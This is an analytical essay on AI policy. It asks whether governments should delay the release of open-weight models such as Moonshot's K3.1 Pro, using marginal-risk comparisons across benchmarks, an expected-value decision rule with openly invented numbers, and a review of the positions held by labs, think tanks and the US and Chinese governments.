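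But permanence alone doesn't justify a delay, since publishing a chemistry textbook is permanent too. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice is irreversible, waiting has extra value if the person choosing expects to learn something in the meantime. A two-week delay would have that value if it were used to finish a biology test, but very little if it were based only on general unease, because officials would know no more at the end than at the beginning.

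Released weights also become less dangerous as defences improve and attackers move to better models. Few people still worry about the first LLaMA model, which leaked in 2023. But a model can do a lot of damage before it is obsolete, and fine-tuning can make it more capable in the meantime.

### Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

A tester might show that a new open-weight model can help someone break into a hospital's network. That is a reason to delay the release only if the model gives better help than models anyone can already download, because otherwise the delay protects nobody.

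This is why many researchers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{expected harm with the release} - \text{expected harm without it}$$

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add. Analysts name a specific threat, work out how serious it already is without open models, and list the existing defences. They then gather evidence of what open models add, assess how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that it was not good enough to estimate the marginal risk.

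The hard part is choosing what to compare the model with, because the scores that Moonshot reported for K3.1 Pro, which ITHome reproduced, lead to very different conclusions depending on the comparison.

| K3.1 Pro compared with | Weights public? | Test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | ExploitBench | −25.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Yes | xdev-bench-hard | −4.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | ExploitBench | +20.3 |
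| GLM-5.3 | Yes | xdev-bench-hard | +23.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | xdev-bench-hard | +47.7 |

Moonshot chose the most lenient comparison when it promised not to extend the "absolute frontier". Under that promise, it could publish a model that scored 99 on ExploitBench. A model should instead be compared with what a misuser could otherwise get, mostly other open-weight models and closed models with their safeguards on.

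K3.1 Pro appears to add little risk compared with DeepSeek's model, but much more compared with GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's model is the better comparison, because someone who wants to misuse a model will pick the strongest one available. But Moonshot's table has no ExploitBench score for DeepSeek's model, so the case for a negligible marginal risk depends entirely on one internal test. All six models score within three points of one another on BioMysteryBench, the only biology benchmark in the table. That benchmark seems to measure ordinary research skill, so it is weak evidence of how much the models could help someone develop biological weapons.

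Marginal risk also depends on how long the new model stays ahead. Twenty-nine days after K3's weights came out, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which did much better than K3 on Moonshot's hacking test. So even if K3 was at first the most dangerous open-weight model for hacking, stopping its release would have prevented roughly a month of extra danger, unless that had also slowed down Z.ai.

The rising baseline that weakened OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss is a problem here too. If each of ten releases made misuse 5% more harmful than the one before, the total increase would be 63%. Evaluators could also compare each model with what was public on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026, to judge whether the releases together had increased the harm too much. They would still need the comparison with existing models to see what stopping a particular release would achieve.

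All this makes it harder for outsiders to judge a model in a week or two. They need to test the new model and its best open rivals the same way, preferably after fine-tuning all of them. UK AISI and CAISI managed only part of this for K3. The critics are therefore right that outsiders usually can't estimate marginal risk well before the weights come out. But a request for two more weeks of testing requires only good reason to think that the unfinished test could change the decision, not an estimate of marginal risk.

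### Who could delay a release, and what the delay would buy

Foreign officials have little direct power over whether a developer uploads a model's weights. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China's support for open weights exploits the lack of American legal tools for regulating them once they are public.

*Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, questions whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only makes people look for it elsewhere. Because several developers are only a month or two apart, the ability will often be available from another provider soon.

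The developer's own government is in a better position to act. In July, China's commerce ministry discussed options with AI companies that went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington. The automatic licences in Beijing's October draft could also delay a release unintentionally. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that an automatic licence for importing goods usually takes ten working days. Two weeks is longer than either of Moonshot's gaps. But a ministry spokesman implied that open-source exports would be much quicker, with companies reporting an export and going ahead at once.

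It is more doubtful that two extra weeks would protect anyone. Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but can no longer decide which country leads in AI. A safety delay doesn't need to decide that, but it helps only if someone uses the time, and most organisations take far longer than two weeks to install even urgent fixes. Anthropic's statement suggests the problem is worse in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defences would take years to build.

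A short delay can still help if someone has a particular job to finish, such as shipping a browser fix or running the fine-tuning test that Moonshot didn't report for K3.1 Pro. In biology, a delay would help mainly if the developer learned something that made it change the model or keep the weights private. Without a job like that, a delay mostly postpones the same harm.

### What a delay costs

Opponents of restrictions usually describe the harm of restricting open models in general. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that the bigger risk at the moment is that the government will damage innovation and liberty by favouring one kind of model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones in the United States and leave other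 countries to lead in open ones.

These costs would be large. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handle close to 60% of the text that passes through the marketplace OpenRouter. According to Inc. Russia, Coinbase's chief executive says the cryptocurrency company halved its AI spending by switching to Kimi and GLM models.

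But a two-week delay costs much less than a ban. Customers could have kept using K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API, for a third less than K3, according to Metro Libre. They would have had to wait only for uses that require the weights, such as running the model privately, fine-tuning it, or buying it from another host. A company that expected the weights to save it $1 million a year would have lost about $38,000 in savings.

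The benefits of a release, like its dangers, are only what it adds to the models already available. If DeepSeek's model would serve a hospital nearly as well as Moonshot's, the hospital loses little by waiting for Moonshot's. An analyst who counts only the added danger but all of the benefits, or the reverse, will misjudge the release.

A delay does more harm if officials keep extending it, or if they delay every release. A startup can plan around a fixed two-week delay far more easily than around a review with no end date.

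### A decision rule

A simple rule combines these considerations. Officials should act if

$$p \times q \times s \times H > C + F$$

where

- *p* is the chance that the action delays the release
- *q* is the chance that the release would otherwise add serious harm
- *s* is the share of that harm the delay would prevent
- *H* is the size of the harm
- *C* is the cost of the delay
- *F* is the cost of future releases that developers make without notice because officials acted this time

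Strictly, *C* should also be multiplied by *p*, because it arises only if the delay happens. Without this correction, the rule slightly understates the case for acting.

The numbers below are invented. Both columns describe delaying the same model's release by two weeks. In A, testers have found that the model can exploit a flaw in a widely used browser, and the browser's maker can send users a fix in that time. In B, testers have found that the model is good at hacking in general, and nobody has a particular plan for the extra time.

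| Quantity (all invented) | A: a fix is on the way | B: no particular plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of delaying the release, *p* | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of serious added harm, *q* | 5% | 5% |
| Share of harm prevented, *s* | 50% | 8% |
| Size of the harm, *H* | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected harm prevented | $100 million | $16 million |
| Cost of delay, *C* | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cost of lost notice, *F* | $20 million | $20 million |
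| Answer | Act | Don't act |

The $10 billion is roughly a former White House adviser's estimate of the damage from NotPetya, a computer worm that spread around the world in 2017. The 8% in B comes from assuming that another developer would publish an equally dangerous model six months later anyway. Fourteen days is about 8% of six months.

A and B differ in the share of harm a delay would prevent, which must exceed 25% for the benefit to outweigh the cost. Pushing harder wouldn't help officials in B, because even a certain delay would prevent only $40 million of expected harm and cost $50 million. Before asking for a delay, officials should find out who would use the extra time and what they would do with it.

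A shorter lead wouldn't strengthen the case for B, because the amount of harm prevented would stay about the same. If the next dangerous model were only a month away, as it was with K3, two weeks would be about half the period of added danger, but the total added harm would also be smaller.

The chance of serious harm also matters, and is the number people know least about. B would justify acting if that chance were above about 16%, while A would not justify acting if it were below 2.5%. Reasonable people could read the same test results and give estimates that far apart.

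The rule is much harder to use for a pandemic. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If *H* is that large and the other numbers in B stay the same, a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm is enough to justify acting. No test can distinguish a one in 10,000 chance from a one in 100,000 chance, so someone who worries about pandemics could use the rule to delay almost any capable model. The worry is still reasonable, but the argument over biology has to be about specific evidence, such as whether a fine-tuned version can guide a novice through a step that currently stops novices.

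### Whether acting would teach developers to give no warning

Acting in the gap could lead developers to stop leaving one, since the gap is their choice. Moonshot published K2.6 and K2.7-Code on the day it announced them. If officials had used the eleven days before K3's release to block it, Moonshot's obvious response would have been to prepare the next model privately with its hosting partners and announce it with a download link.

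Everyone would then lose the notice, including security teams that never asked for a delay. *F* stands for this loss. It can't be very large, though, if nobody does anything useful with the notice, and a government that never acts for fear of losing the notice gets little use from it.

Something similar can happen with rules that take effect later. Beijing's October draft would not cover technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk notes gives companies an incentive to rush out models above the size threshold before the rule is final. Colville reports that DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, four days after the draft. K3.1 Pro, which is above the threshold, followed on 4 November, while officials were still taking comments. Neither company has said the draft influenced its timing, and both releases may have been planned long before.

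Moonshot's handling of K3.1 Pro is the best evidence against the incentive problem. American officials threatened the company between the announcement and release of K3, but three months later it left a gap again for K3.1 Pro, one day longer than the first.

How much this should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Suppose a threatened developer has a 50% chance of leaving a gap next time if threats strongly discourage notice, and a 90% chance if they don't. (These numbers are invented too.) Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing the K3.1 Pro gap, lower their estimate of the chance that threats strongly discourage notice from 50% to 36%, a real but modest change.

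The case may also be less informative than this. The threats concerned distillation, not the release of the weights, and officials had not carried them out by October. Moonshot therefore learned that it could announce a model, receive threats and publish on time. It might have drawn a different lesson if a threat had stopped K3. No government seems to have forced a developer to delay an announced open-weight language model, so nobody knows how developers would respond if one did.

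Moonshot also still had commercial reasons to leave a gap, and these may outweigh a vague threat. Officials could make giving notice even more attractive. For example, they could promise to keep any requested delay short for developers that give 30 days' notice and give testers early access. Requiring notice by law would deal with the problem more directly, at least for developers the law can reach.

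### Who holds which position

Almost no one in the 2026 debate openly called for a complete ban on open-weight models. People disagreed about whether governments should require tests before release and whether anyone should be able to block a model that does badly on them.

The July letter makes three main arguments for keeping open models available. First, open weights let many companies build and host AI, which creates competition and lowers prices. Second, researchers can study open models for flaws, and defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Third, relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since one company's breach or mistake can affect everyone who depends on it. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including Amazon, which had not signed in July.

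The argument about competition is strong against a ban but weak against a two-week test, because the same companies would still compete afterwards. The security argument is stronger against a delay, since defenders who won't send their code to Moonshot would have to wait for the weights. The argument about dependence on a few suppliers is the strongest of the three against discretionary power. An official who can delay an open release for good reasons could also delay one to protect a closed competitor.

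The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that many signatories gain from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if many small companies build AI than if a handful of closed labs do. These interests are relevant, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

OpenAI signed the letter, although it sells closed models and has accused DeepSeek of distilling them. But Krywko reported that Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, argued on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". The two positions are compatible, since a company can want open models to exist without wanting them to dominate. OpenAI's conduct with gpt-oss, an open model it published only after its own worst-case test, is probably better evidence of its view than either statement.

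Anthropic wants all sufficiently capable models to pass mandatory tests before release for hacking, biological and alignment risks (the last being the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend). It would apply the same tests to open and closed models from every country, and exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models because criminals "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He accepts that the tests would have to be global to work and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons.

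Critics also see self-interest. David Sacks called Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The proposed exemption partly answers this charge, because a university wouldn't have to pay for the tests. But an open-weight developer just behind the leaders would, and it is the developer most likely to take Anthropic's customers. Public funding for the tests would weaken the objection considerably.

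Other supporters of testing would also encourage open releases. *Beyond the Binary* would let demonstrated safety decide how open a model can be. In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving American labs the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, the labs would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Defenders would then know when to expect a release, testers would know their deadline, and developers would have a reason to accept both.

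The US government once had a plan of roughly this kind. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence on marginal risk, compare it with preset thresholds, and be ready to act if a model crossed one. The Commerce Department similarly judged in its January 2025 export rule that the benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", as quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

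The government has kept part of the monitoring the NTIA advised but dropped the plan for using it. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models for their "geostrategic value", and the testing framework of August 2026 left them out. CAISI still tested some open models after that, but no public threshold connects its results to any action.

### How delays look from other countries

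People in India or Brazil may worry less about the model than about who controls access to it. The Hindustan Times editorial argues that open weights are valuable because they end a dependence that lets one government switch off another country's AI overnight. Shivam explains that China's draft controls could leave Indian companies unsure about future releases and commercial use.

In October 2026 Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS took up the same concern in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. He treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open models and considers what it means for AI sovereignty. A country that has built its public services on Kimi can keep its copy for ever, but it can't count on getting the next version if a ministry in Beijing has to approve it.

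Even a well-justified delay would affect these users, who would have no say in it. But their interests are mixed. A hospital in Brazil could lose access to a useful model, but it could also be harmed by someone misusing it. Officials could reduce the unfairness by sharing test results with other governments and setting the same end date for everyone.

### Rules made beforehand and decisions made in a hurry

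The American order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows the risk of improvising. It had no public threshold, and the government reversed it within weeks. In the meantime, competitors used it in their marketing. According to Lawfare, Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 by promising borderless access, and the Japanese developer Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats these launches as responses to the order, but Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before June, so the order probably affected the model's marketing more than its development.

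Other governments were watching as well. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the export controls Beijing was considering in July as mirroring the American order. But China had its own reasons to worry about powerful models, so it might have considered them even without the American order.

If officials set a rule beforehand, they don't have to argue about whether to act while the release date approaches. A rule also reduces developers' incentive to release without notice, because a developer that passes the test has nothing to fear from announcing early.

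But a rule can measure the wrong thing. On ChinaTalk's reading, a model needs a licence under Beijing's draft if it meets any one of the three thresholds. By 20 October, no Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, and four, including K3, had reached the size threshold. Z.ai and DeepSeek had no model that large, so neither threshold would cover GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, two of the strongest open-weight models for hacking. The top-ten ranking might cover them, but it could also cover a weak but popular model, since usage is one of its measures. ChinaTalk adds that a developer could keep its next model just under the size threshold of two trillion parameters.

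CNAS notes the opposite error: a badly drawn rule lets a dangerous open model through, and the model spreads around the world. It is therefore better to use size and computing power to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide whether to delay them. Officials also need some power to act on a danger that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. The rule could limit that power to a single delay of, say, 14 days, and require officials to publish their reason.

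Safety powers can also serve trade aims. China's commerce ministry justified its draft by citing the risk that hostile groups could attack infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times. But the draft also covers solar panels and cell therapies, and ChinaTalk describes the control list as a "toolbox of weaponizable dependencies". Colville recalls that in 2025 the ministry disrupted global rare earth supplies mainly by processing ordinary export licences slowly. It could hold up an AI model the same way, without announcing a ban.

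The United States has mixed the two aims as well. American officials threatened Moonshot over stolen technology just as Moonshot's cheap model was drawing customers from American companies. Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese models would protect firms like his from competition.

One way to tell a safety measure from a trade measure is to ask whether it would apply to a domestic model with the same test results. The American threats of July fail this test because the August framework exempts American open-weight models regardless of their hacking ability. Most of Beijing's draft also fails because it would restrict sending a dangerous model abroad but not publishing it to users inside China.
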